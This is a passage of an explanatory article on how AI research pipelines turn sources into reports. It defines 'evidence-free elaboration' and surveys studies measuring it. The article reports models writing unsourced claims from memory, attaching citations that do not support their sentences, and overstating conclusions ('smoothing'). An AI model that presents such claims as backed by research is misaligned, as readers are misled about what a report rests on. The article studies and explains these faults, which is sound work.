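# Evidence-free elaboration in AI writing pipelines and how to catch it

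## How an AI writing pipeline turns sources into a published draft

An AI writing pipeline is a chain of AI steps that searches for material, takes notes on it, drafts a text, reviews the draft and publishes the result. Most steps are calls to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known pipelines are the "deep research" products, which take a typed request and return a long report with references. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, describes the designs as converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. Businesses and academics use the reports for work that would take a person hours, according to the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*

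These systems search first so that the text will be based on sources. But in many of them, the model that writes the report never receives the full source pages. It works from other models' notes on those pages, and it can keep writing beyond what the notes cover without any change in style. Readers then can't easily tell which sentences are sourced.

### The roles

AI-Q, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and MS-Agent, from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, are good examples because they are open source, so anyone can read their code. In May 2026 they ranked first and second among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a test of 100 research tasks. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both systems step by step and finds the same roles in each. These roles belong to agents, which are models that run in a loop and can use tools such as a search engine.

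A searcher cuts retrieved pages down to extracts and short summaries. A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations. An orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. ModelScope's MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts one chapter at a time, and AI-Q has a planner, which writes the outline. The labels vary between projects. For example, the *MS-Agent* page uses "Researcher" for the agent that directs the searcher and reporter.

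The versions that Hirsch and colleagues tested ran on models of very different strength:

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | GPT-5.2 | none; the orchestrator plans |
| Searcher | Tavily, a commercial search service | GPT-5 nano |
| Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | GPT-5 mini |
| Reporter | none; the orchestrator drafts | GPT-5 mini |
| Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 |

Smaller models do most of the reading, and the strongest model mostly reads what they wrote. *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II* (Biswas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher agent in NVIDIA's benchmark entry processed four times as much text as the planner and orchestrator combined.

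### From request to outline

Suppose someone asks for a comparison of two ways to let a language model answer questions about a company's documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the documents and passes the best matches to the model. In the long-context approach, the model receives the full documents.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, AI-Q first uses one model call to decide whether a request needs a direct reply, a quick lookup or deep research. Before deep research, a "clarifier" can ask the user for missing context and the kind of output wanted. The result is the brief, which states what the report has to deliver. In Haystack, a framework made by deepset, a model rewrites the user's query into a brief, and the model that later writes the report works from that brief and the collected notes.

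The next step is the outline. A tutorial from NVIDIA shows the plan that AI-Q's planner produced for this comparison. It has a title, a table of contents with headings such as "Factual Accuracy and Hallucination Rates", and a list of search queries, each with the sections it should feed and a short rationale. NVIDIA deliberately gives the researcher the plan without the reasoning behind it, because models tend to miss instructions buried in very long inputs. So if the planner's reasoning included doubts about a heading, such as whether anyone has published hallucination rates, the researcher won't see them unless they are also in the plan.

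AI-Q's planner searches before it finalizes the outline. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* documentation describes it as alternating between searching and revising the outline. In the benchmark entry, one sub-agent surveyed the available information, and a second designed the report and ran its own searches to test the structure.

MS-Agent's orchestrator writes its plan before any web search. TrajectoryKit, third on the same leaderboard, also splits up the question before it retrieves anything, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) puts planning first in its description of the field. An outline written this way can only reflect the request and what the model learned in training about similar reports. It may include a heading on hallucination rates when the later search finds opinions but no rates, and that heading stays unless a later step removes it. Searching first reduces this risk but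 doesn't eliminate it, because a planner can find many pages on a subject without finding the figure a section needs.

### From web pages to notes

For each query, AI-Q's search service gives the researcher only the top three results. It provides text copied verbatim from the pages, along with an answer paragraph that it composes from the combined results.

MS-Agent gives GPT-5 nano the text of one page at a time, up to 50,000 characters (very roughly 8,000 words of English), and the model returns a summary and key excerpts. Pages under 2,000 characters go through whole. In a long official report, the 50,000-character limit can easily fall before the tables and appendices. GPT-5 nano also doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't favor the passages relevant to the brief. Haystack has the same default limit but uses the question when summarizing each page. Even a word-for-word extract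 can mislead if it leaves out a preceding sentence with the condition that made it true, and Hirsch and colleagues count that as an error in its own right.

The researcher then merges this material into source notes, which are stored extracts or summaries that the drafting step uses. An AI-Q note is prose with numbered citations. In the version that Hirsch and colleagues examined, it ended with the search engine's snippets from the cited pages. An MS-Agent note is a structured record with an identifier, a title, the content, any contradicting evidence, a summary, and a list of source addresses with quality grades. The list applies to the whole note, so a note with five sentences and three sources does not record which source backs which sentence. Other designs link evidence to text more closely, such as the curated evidence store that Culatana, Bora and Li built at Atlassian (*Orchestrating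 Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG*, 2026).

Merging drops the sources' own wording, and with it any qualification that the note leaves out. In NVIDIA's benchmark entry, several specialist agents researched the same topic, one looking for statistics, another for counterarguments and so on, and the researcher merged their findings into one brief. Another model call then compared the brief with the specialists' original output to recover relevant material, evidently because the designers expected merging to lose some.

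Pipelines compress their sources deliberately, because raw search results are long and noisy. Biswas and colleagues argue that such results degrade the orchestrator's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* calls compression the essence of search. MS-Agent also compresses as a run goes on, pruning old search output and summarizing when the run grows too long.

### From notes to a published report

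The drafter is whichever model turns the notes into prose. In the AI-Q version that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the drafter is the orchestrator. It has the notes, the plan, and a registry with the title and address of every page the run retrieved. The registry lets the orchestrator cite a page based on its title alone, and Hirsch and colleagues designed their test to catch this.

AI-Q runs two rounds of research by default. After each round, the orchestrator updates the draft and looks for gaps that call for another search. Every agent has a cap on its tool calls. When an agent reaches the cap, the software first prompts the model to synthesize and then removes its tools, so that it can only write. Another check examines the report's length and section structure and sends an incomplete report back for continuation. The orchestrator's prompt also includes an instruction to fall back on "best-effort"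 analysis when the search tools return too little. Each of these measures is sensible, since a run of thirty or more steps has to end somewhere and the report should be complete. But together they make it likely that the model will write a section even when the notes for it are thin.

The later edition of NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes a newer version of AI-Q in which a separate writer does the drafting. The writer reads the plan, the notes and the registry but has no search tools. The notes now have a place for gaps and a judgment of the evidence, as well as for findings and sources. In MS-Agent, the reporter drafts from the notes and the researchers' syntheses of them, and the orchestrator then edits the draft by replacing passages. At some point, the system has to convert its internal note identifiers into web addresses, because readers can't use the identifiers to find the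 sources.

Review in these systems consists mostly of more model calls. AI-Q has an optional refiner that rewrites the report with access to the researchers' briefs, and its instructions include adding numbers to vague claims. If several pipelines have run in parallel, a proofreading pass removes traces of the process so that the merged text reads like one author's work. Ordinary software then compares each cited URL with the registry, deletes citations that match nothing and renumbers the rest. This catches invented links but doesn't check each sentence against the page it cites.

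Anthropic's research system adds citations after the lead agent has finished. A separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. A citation added this way shows that a matching document was found after the sentence was written, but it doesn't show where the sentence came from.

Readers of the published draft see only the prose and the list of links. Whoever runs the system keeps the plan, the notes, the pages dropped during the process and the log of deleted citations.

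### Two stores of information

Besides the notes, the drafter can draw on whatever its model absorbed in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over time, separates what a model learned in training from what it takes from documents by running the same models under three conditions. Given only a question q, the model f produces the answer a = f(q). Given the right documents D as well, it produces a = f(q, D). In the third condition, it gets C, whatever a search retrieved, instead of D, and produces a = f(q, C). A drafter is one step further from the sources, because it receives notes on C. Even good notes can't ensure that a draft relies only on its sources, because f is part of every case and its training still influences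 every sentence.

What a model recalls from training is often correct. In an example from *PAIRS* (2025), which tests when a model can do without retrieval, a question required comparing birth dates, and the model recalled them and answered correctly. The paper also warns that noisy search results can mislead a model on such questions. Memory is less dependable for precise facts such as numbers, dates and counts, which readers of a research report are likely to reuse. The larger problem is that nobody can check a sentence against a model's parameters as they can against a page.

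Readers also can't tell from the prose or its citations whether a sentence came from the notes or from the model's memory. Hirsch and colleagues quote a sentence that AI-Q's orchestrator wrote about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety. The sentence links to the study, but two parts of it had no basis in the notes. The linked article does discuss some of those points, which suggests that the model learned them in training. In another report, the same orchestrator paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the citation.

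### Claims, citations and how to count them

How a draft reads doesn't show whether its sources support it, so a checker has to compare the draft with the sources. A claim is a statement in the draft that someone can check on its own against a source. A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would accept that the claim follows from it. A citation is the mark, usually a number or a link, that ties a statement to a source.

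A citation may support only some of the claims in a sentence. An AI-Q researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and that this was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited supports the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from documents the sentence did not cite.

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their own citations. Computing it requires a checker to decide which statements need a source. Hirsch and colleagues exempt previews, transitions, summaries of earlier material and inferences from it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

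If a draft has 40 statements that need a source and its citations fully support 24 of them, recall is 60%. If 27 of its 30 citations support their statements, precision is 90%. The two can differ widely because an uncited claim lowers only recall. AI-Q, for example, scored 64.5% on recall and 87.6% on precision over 50 tasks. Deleting a bad citation improves precision but doesn't make the sentence any better supported.

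Checking every sentence of a long report by hand is slow, so an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, does most of this counting. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for all their automated checks. Anthropic tried several judges, each grading a different aspect of a report, but found that a single call with one prompt agreed best with human graders. The prompt's criteria included whether claims matched their sources and whether the report answered everything asked. Anthropic also kept human testers, who noticed that early versions consistently chose search-optimized content farms over academic papers.

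## What evidence-free elaboration is and what it is not

Citation recall counts the statements whose citations fall short, but it doesn't explain the shortfall. Sometimes the drafter had a source and dropped the citation, as AI-Q's orchestrator did with the Berkshire Hathaway letter. Sometimes it had nothing to cite and wrote the sentence anyway. That is evidence-free elaboration. A sentence is a case of it when all of these hold:

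1. The sentence asserts something that a reader could reasonably ask a source for.
2. Nothing in the source notes supports it.
3. Nothing in the text tells the reader so.

A transition such as "Costs are a separate matter" is not evidence-free elaboration, because it makes no claim that anyone could look up. "The sources give no cost, but projects of this size are usually expensive" doesn't count either, because readers can see that it is a guess. Adding only "probably" to a claim isn't enough to exempt it, because readers learn that the fact is in doubt but not that the search found nothing.

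A sentence is evidence-free elaboration if the notes don't support it, even if it is true and a web page confirms it. An error copied from the notes doesn't count, because the draft has a source for it, though a bad one. AI-Q's sentence about the Japanese food safety study is hard to classify because a checker with the notes and a checker with the linked article would disagree about it.

"Evidence-free elaboration" is a descriptive label, since the field has no standard name for the problem. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI output in finance, treats it as a lack of "source discipline", where models that lack evidence fill the gap with plausible content instead of refusing or flagging it. The OPPO AI Agent Team has a related category, "strategic content fabrication".

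Most people would probably call evidence-free elaboration "hallucination", but researchers have never agreed on what that word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces an early split between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add information that can't be verified from the source. Evidence-free elaboration is extrinsic. Later work stretched the term "hallucination" to cover false statements about the world, ignored instructions and faulty logic. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

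They propose reserving the word for answers that are both confident and incorrect. That makes sense for quiz questions with known answers, but it works less well for a research report. It leaves out true sentences that have no source, and it requires finding out whether a sentence is true before classifying it, which a checker who has only the draft and the notes can't do.

### An example: the town library

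In an invented example, someone asks a pipeline for a report on the redesign of a town library. The notes contain two facts: the library reopened in March 2024 after 14 months, and yearly visits rose from 41,000 to 58,000. The draft has five sentences.

| | Sentence in the draft | Citation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The library reopened in March 2024 after 14 months. | yes | supported |
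| (b) | Visits rose by about 41%. | yes | supported, by inference |
| (c) | The renovation required substantial investment. | no | evidence-free elaboration |
| (d) | Residents have widely welcomed it. | no | evidence-free elaboration |
| (e) | The visits prove that the redesign succeeded. | yes | smoothing |

Sentence (a) repeats a note. The figure in (b) isn't in the notes, but anyone can calculate it from them by dividing 17,000 extra visits by 41,000, which gives 0.4146.

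For (c), the notes don't include a cost. Fourteen months of work suggests a large project, but a small crew may have worked slowly, or a local firm may have donated the labor. The sentence is quite likely true, but a reader would still be right to ask how much the town spent.

Sentence (d) is a closer call because of the visits, but they don't show that residents welcomed the change. A visitor count measures trips, so it can rise because the same people come more often, and it doesn't measure the opinions of people who stayed away. A survey or a few letters to the local paper would be evidence that residents welcomed the change, but the notes have neither.

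Sentence (e) has some evidence behind it. More people came, which is one thing a redesign might aim for. But "prove" is too strong, and it relies on the unstated assumption that the redesign caused the increase. The library may also have extended its opening hours, or the earlier figure may come from an unusually quiet year.

### A quick test: would it fit other subjects?

Most evidence-free elaboration is general. A drafter with no facts about one library's budget can still write what people usually write about building projects. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to help editors spot chatbot text, explains this as regression to the mean. A language model tends to produce statistically likely wording, and specific facts are statistically rare. In the guide's example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

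The guide describes the results as generic statements "that could equally apply to many topics". One way to test for this is to swap the subject for another of the same kind and see whether the sentence still reads well. "The renovation required substantial investment" would suit a school, a swimming pool or a bridge, but "Visits rose from 41,000 to 58,000" would be false of almost any other library.

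The guide's real examples often follow a specific fact with a general claim. An article on the Algerian town of Douera gave its 2008 census population as about 56,998, then added "creating a lively community within its borders", which would fit any town. An article on a fish from Lake Malawi stated that no conservation assessment existed, then named overfishing, pollution and habitat destruction as possible threats, as one could for nearly any fish.

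Generality is not part of the definition, so the test errs in both directions. If the notes included a council report that called the investment substantial, (c) would have a source but still sound generic. "The renovation cost $2.3 million" passes the test, but if the notes gave no cost, it would be worse than (c) because readers are more likely to reuse a number. The guide's editors also warn that these patterns are only potential signs of a problem, and that models learned many of them from human writing. The test is therefore useful for choosing which sentences to check first, but a checker still has to compare them with the notes.

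### Faults that look similar

The best-known fault of AI writing is citing works that don't exist. A link check like AI-Q's catches many of these invented references, but it doesn't catch evidence-free elaboration, which has either no citation or a real one.

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, expected invented references to be its main problem. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported in January 2026 that staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles by hand and found fake sources in only 7%. But more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The articles came from new editors who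 used chatbots up to mid-2025, so the rates don't carry over to today's research pipelines, but they do show that a citation to a real source is poor evidence that the source supports the claim.

The staff found misattribution, which is a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. Misattribution and evidence-free elaboration can overlap. Other documents did support the percentage in the PwC sentence, so the fix is to cite them. When no document in the notes supports the claim, the sentence is evidence-free elaboration with a misleading citation, and moving the citation won't help. Wiki Education's reviewers compared each sentence with its cited source, so their count can't separate the two problems. The Wikipedia guide describes the same problem in newer chatbots that search the web. They may attribute a remark about "lasting influence" to a named critic such as Roger Ebert, whether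 or not Ebert wrote anything similar.

A draft can also contradict its sources. RAGTruth, a dataset of AI answers with the errors marked, separates "conflict" from "baseless" information, which is the closest existing category to evidence-free elaboration. The difference matters when choosing a checking tool. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 76% of the obvious baseless material and 83% of the subtle kind, but only 16% of the obvious conflicts and 18% of the subtle ones. Its developers suspect that baseless text is easier to detect because it brings in information absent from the input, while a contradiction reuses the source's material.

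Legitimate inference is harder to separate from elaboration, because both produce sentences that appear in no note. One way to tell them apart is to write down what the reader has to add to get from the notes to the sentence. For (b), the reader adds only arithmetic. For (e), the reader adds the premise that the redesign caused the rise, and could ask for a source for that premise. If the added step needs evidence, the notes don't support the conclusion.

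Hirsch and colleagues exempt recaps only when they repeat what the earlier passage established. If the body of the report states that visits rose by 41% and the conclusion describes the library as "thriving", then "thriving" is a new claim. Repeating (c) in a recap doesn't add any support for it.

### Smoothing

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied conclusions like (e) in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a claim smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from a body of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. The partial support distinguishes smoothing from evidence-free elaboration. It also makes smoothing harder to catch with a sentence-by-sentence check, since each cited document may support the claim while the full set supports only a more cautious one.

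They found three recurring patterns. Some reports combined separate findings into a result that nobody had tested. For example, one described three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run and concluded that combining them "ensures" short delays. Others presented a result from one setting as generally true. The rest used conclusive language, such as "definitively proves", for findings that the sources stated cautiously.

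The SmoothScore method has five steps. In the paper's main example, someone asks which of two ways of building image-capable models is more promising. One turns images into tokens, as language models do with text, and the other centers on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The answer from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, was that image tokens appear more promising.

1. **Claim extraction.** A model pulls out the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, in the report's own words and with every hedge intact.
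2. **Evidence.** Two agents go through the full text of every document the report cites. A support agent collects passages that back the claim, and a skeptic agent collects passages that contradict or limit it. One cited paper supplied both. In it, the token-based model Emu3 beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings but scored lower on a benchmark.
3. **Aspects.** A model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the claim, such as the relative performance of the two approaches, and merges duplicates.
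4. **Assignment.** Each passage goes under the topic it discusses, whichever side it favors. The two Emu3 results end up next to each other.
5. **Scoring.** A judge model, GPT-5, decides on the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the evidence. The score is 1 if the claim can stand, 2 if it needs an added caveat, 3 if its scope, comparison or confidence has to change, 4 if the whole conclusion has to become narrower or mixed, and 5 if it needs replacing.

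Luna's conclusion scored 4. Organizing the evidence by topic means that the judge weighs comparable findings instead of counting documents for and against.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran SmoothScore on seven systems, using questions from four datasets of research tasks. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. For each system, the table gives the lowest and highest share at or above that threshold across the four datasets.

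| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 0–0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 0–1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 0–1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 0–0.9% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55–73% | 1.5–7.4% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 59–69% | 0.2–3.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 0–1.8% |

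At least 22% of claims scored 3 or more for every system on every dataset. The exact percentages depend a good deal on the judge. When two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand, they gave identical scores to 58% and came within one point on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with the first annotator about as often, at 56% and 93%. But of the claims GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that annotator agreed on only 62%, so a human count of misleading claims could differ noticeably. The ranking of the systems looks more reliable. The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, and the annotator and every judge model the researchers tried put the three in the same order.

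In the last column, a score of 5 covers pure hallucination, where the cited documents never establish the claim. Such scores are rare outside QUEST's reports, so the main conclusions of the reports usually have some basis in the documents they cite. This may look like good news about evidence-free elaboration.

That doesn't extend to the rest of the report. The extraction prompt tells the model to skip background, definitions and individual supporting findings. Luna's reports on one dataset had a median length of about 1,800 words, and SmoothScore extracted around seven claims from each. It would skip sentences like (c) and (d). Even in a main conclusion, an unsupported side detail affects the score only if correcting it would change the overall message.

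SmoothScore also can't show where a claim came from. It compares claims with the full text of the cited pages, which the systems often hadn't opened. On the same dataset, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. (Sonnet 5's search results are encrypted, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much text it saw.) A model could write a conclusion from memory, cite a page based on a snippet, and get a good score because the page happens to agree.

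Working from snippets probably also causes some of the smoothing, since the qualifications tend to be in the body of a paper. To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited, plus instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

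This repair works for smoothing because the missing caveats are in the sources. A writer can fix (e) from the notes by writing "Visits rose by about 41%, though the figures don't show why." Rewording won't fix (c), because someone has to find the cost, cut the sentence or tell the reader that the cost is unknown.

### Why a true sentence can still be a defect

Many evidence-free sentences are true, and (c) probably would be if the library existed. The argument that they are defects anyway goes like this:

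1. Readers of a report with citations assume that its factual statements rest on the research, unless the text tells them otherwise.
2. An evidence-free sentence doesn't rest on the research, and nothing in the text tells them so.
3. So readers get a false idea of what the sentence rests on, whether or not it is true.
4. They rely on that idea when they decide what to check, quote or act on.
5. A sentence that misleads readers about something they rely on is defective.

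The second premise is true by definition, and the third follows from the first two. As for the fourth, Wiki Education observed that when a claim fails verification, it's impossible to tell whether it is true. The reader has to do the research again. According to a later Wiki Education post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. Text can go back if it has a matching paragraph, but not if the person merely insists that it is true.

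Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, give the clearest demonstration that a claim can be true without the text supporting it. They wrote short texts about people who shared names with 995 celebrities and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age bracket and country. The models had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise answer "cannot determine". One text said that Sheryl Crow enjoyed long walks and kept a vegetable garden, and GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment.

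When the text gave no occupation, Luna supplied the celebrity's real one 17% of the time. It never did so for made-up names. Across the three labels, it filled in 359 blanks from memory. The texts supported none of these answers, though 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them, but the texts described ordinary people, such as a Sheryl Crow with a vegetable garden, who might only share the celebrity's name.

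The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, left all of these fields blank. When a text gave an occupation that conflicted with the celebrity's, all three models followed the text, so a test that checked only for contradictions would have missed Luna's behavior.

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. When Wang and Song added a warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place, the rate for occupations rose from 17% to about 26%. This makes sense if Luna took accuracy to mean being right about the world, because it recalls facts about famous people very well. An editor who demands only that every sentence be true may likewise get more sentences written from memory.

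The first premise is the one critics can attack, most obviously by pointing to common knowledge. Nobody expects a source for the statement that libraries lend books. Wikipedia's editors even list oversourcing as a sign of AI writing, since chatbots often name a source in the text for uncontroversial facts that a human editor might leave unsourced. The definition allows for this by covering only claims for which a reader could *reasonably* want a source.

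A sharper version of the objection is that (c) is common knowledge too, because everyone knows that renovations cost money. If that is all (c) means, it needs no source, but it adds nothing to a report on this library. Readers will take it to mean that this town spent a lot on this building, and they could reasonably ask for a figure. The sentence can seem both safe and informative because it allows both readings.

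The objection does leave some cases unclear. A librarian and a taxpayer will disagree about what is too obvious to need a source, and so will two people computing citation recall. But a sentence that clearly needs a source is still unsupported without one.

A more serious objection is that cutting everything the notes don't support would remove true and useful information. A physician writing a review article includes many things learned from years of practice without citing a source, and readers benefit. Language models also contain a great deal of knowledge, and Luna was right 98.6% of the time.

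I think this objection succeeds against deletion as a blanket rule, but less so against the argument itself.

The physician has a name and a record, so a skeptical reader can write and ask where a statement comes from, which isn't possible with a model's parameters. The 98.6% figure also comes from some of the most-viewed people on Wikipedia, who are covered extensively in a model's training data. A model may have learned nothing relevant about a small-town library beyond how such reports usually go.

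Useful background can stay in the report if the text labels it as background, for example with "The sources collected for this report don't cover costs; in general, ...". Readers then know what the sentence is based on, so it is no longer evidence-free elaboration, and they can decide whether to check it. But a pipeline can add that label only if it can distinguish sentences that came from the notes from those that came from the model's memory.

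## How often unsupported text reaches the final draft and where it enters

Counting evidence-free elaboration exactly requires the source notes, which most commercial products don't reveal. Researchers have usually had to compare reports with the pages they cite or the pages the search returned. They also count different things (failures, articles, citations or individual claims), so it makes no sense to average or rank the percentages below.

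### Shares of failures and articles

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team used about 1,000 reports to build DEFT, a list of 14 ways deep research systems fail. Five language models from different companies described what had gone wrong in each report. The team then merged these descriptions into the final list, while human experts labeled samples and discussed their disagreements. "Strategic content fabrication" was the most common type, at 18.95% of recorded failures. Failure to gather enough outside information came second, at 16.30%.

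The 19% is the share of recorded failures that are fabrications, not the share of reports or sentences that contain them. Suppose a system has 100 recorded failures and 19 of them are fabrications. If its developers fix 50 of the others, fabrications make up 38% of the remaining failures, although the system fabricates as much as before.

This type of failure covers unsupported terms, methods and references that look professional. An invented statistical method with an impressive name would count, and vaguer filler could too. The team compared human labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and found close agreement, but only on whether a failure belonged to reasoning, retrieval or generation. It's less clear how reliably anyone can tell fabrication from other types in the same group, such as "deficient analytical rigor".

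Wiki Education's two-thirds failure rate is the share of flagged articles that contained at least one unsupported sentence, so it doesn't show on its own how much of the text was unsupported. Wiki Education later reported that the share of articles flagged as AI-written had fallen each term since it began intervening in mid-2025.

### Citations that fail a fact check

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions, then used software to pair each sentence of the resulting reports with its citation. They checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. A language model did the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its fact checks by hand to calibrate it.

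For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. So a reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually be reassured, whether or not the page contains the fact.

The software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. It can therefore mark a sentence as unsupported after checking it against a page that was cited only for a later sentence. The count excludes passages with no citation, which probably contain much of the evidence-free elaboration.

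Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with seven limits on the number of tool calls. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The "42% drop" is the average of two falls, of 62 and 22 percentage points. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so the researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which the models find relevant pages but mix up what each one contains.

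Both models got worse with more searching, but the size of GPT-5.4's decline is doubtful. It passed 47.7% of fact checks in the main comparison, where commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but only 17% to 37% with caps of 70 to 150. A model that searches more also probably writes a longer report with more specific claims, which fail fact checks more easily, so overload isn't the only possible explanation for the decline.

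### Claims that no retrieved page supports

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, the drafter may have had a good source and cited the wrong one. A checker has to look beyond the cited page to find out.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems and checked each statement in the answers against every source the system listed. They published the results as of August 27, 2025. For each answer, they built two grids with statements as rows and listed sources as columns. The first grid marks which sources a statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it. If a statement's row in the second grid is empty, no listed source supports it.

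Among deep research products, the share of relevant statements with no support was 12.5% for GPT-5, 53.6% for Gemini, 90.2% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. Ordinary search chatbots ranged from 23% to 47%.

These numbers need more caution than most. The judge model's decisions correlated only moderately (0.62) with human decisions across 100 checks. About 15% of the pages wouldn't load, so a statement supported only by a paywalled article would count as unsupported.

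Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report the share of all statements that are relevant to the question and the share of those relevant statements that have no support. These shares have different denominators, so we shouldn't expect them to add up to 100%. Yet they add up to exactly 100% for three of the seven configurations in the deep research results, including GPT-5's (87.5% and 12.5%). This suggests an error in calculating or copying at least some of the figures. The systems may well differ a lot, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

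Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, separated missing citations from missing evidence. They studied chatbot answers, which are much shorter than research reports. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated 171,264 conversations, and the researchers also ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' programming interfaces. They broke answers that used web search into individual claims and looked for support in three places:

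- **The citation right after the claim.** It supported 30% to 46% of claims. Other pages cited elsewhere in the answer supported a further share.
- **Pages the search returned but the answer never cited.** For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, these supported 14% to 53% of claims.
- **Neither.** Upwards of 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page.

Only the last group could be evidence-free elaboration. For the uncited pages, the evidence existed but the chatbot didn't cite it, which a better citation step could fix.

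Amani and colleagues suggest that the claims in the last group came from the models' training. That's likely true of many of them, but the judge may have missed support for some. The researchers validated the judge on only 30 examples. It matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 93% of them, but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement).

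Claims with no supporting page also scored lower on factual accuracy. For ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. For Grok the scores were 3.40 and 4.40. This is some evidence against trusting a model's memory outside the celebrity facts that Wang and Song tested, where Luna was nearly always right. But the grader was a model with web search, which would have difficulty confirming a claim that no page supports.

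In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the definition closest to evidence-free elaboration. They call a claim fabricated if nothing the system retrieved supports it, and misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. To apply this to commercial products, they reconstructed each run from the steps visible in the web interface. Across six systems, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were fabricated and 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributed.

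These figures include claims from the systems' intermediate summaries, some of which never reach a reader. The test was also deliberately hard. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 tasks because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and they altered the other 25 to have no answer. Ordinary requests would presumably produce fewer fabrications.

They had the whole run, so they could also look at when errors began. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that later errors seemed to build on came in the first third of the run. But the method links two claims when one implies the other, which doesn't prove that the first caused the second. In every system, at most 1.8% of planned actions visibly rested on an earlier error.

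### Testing each agent against its own inputs

A reconstructed web trace can show roughly when an error appeared, but not what input each model had at the time. Hirsch and colleagues could find this out because they used open-source systems and logged all of each agent's inputs and outputs.

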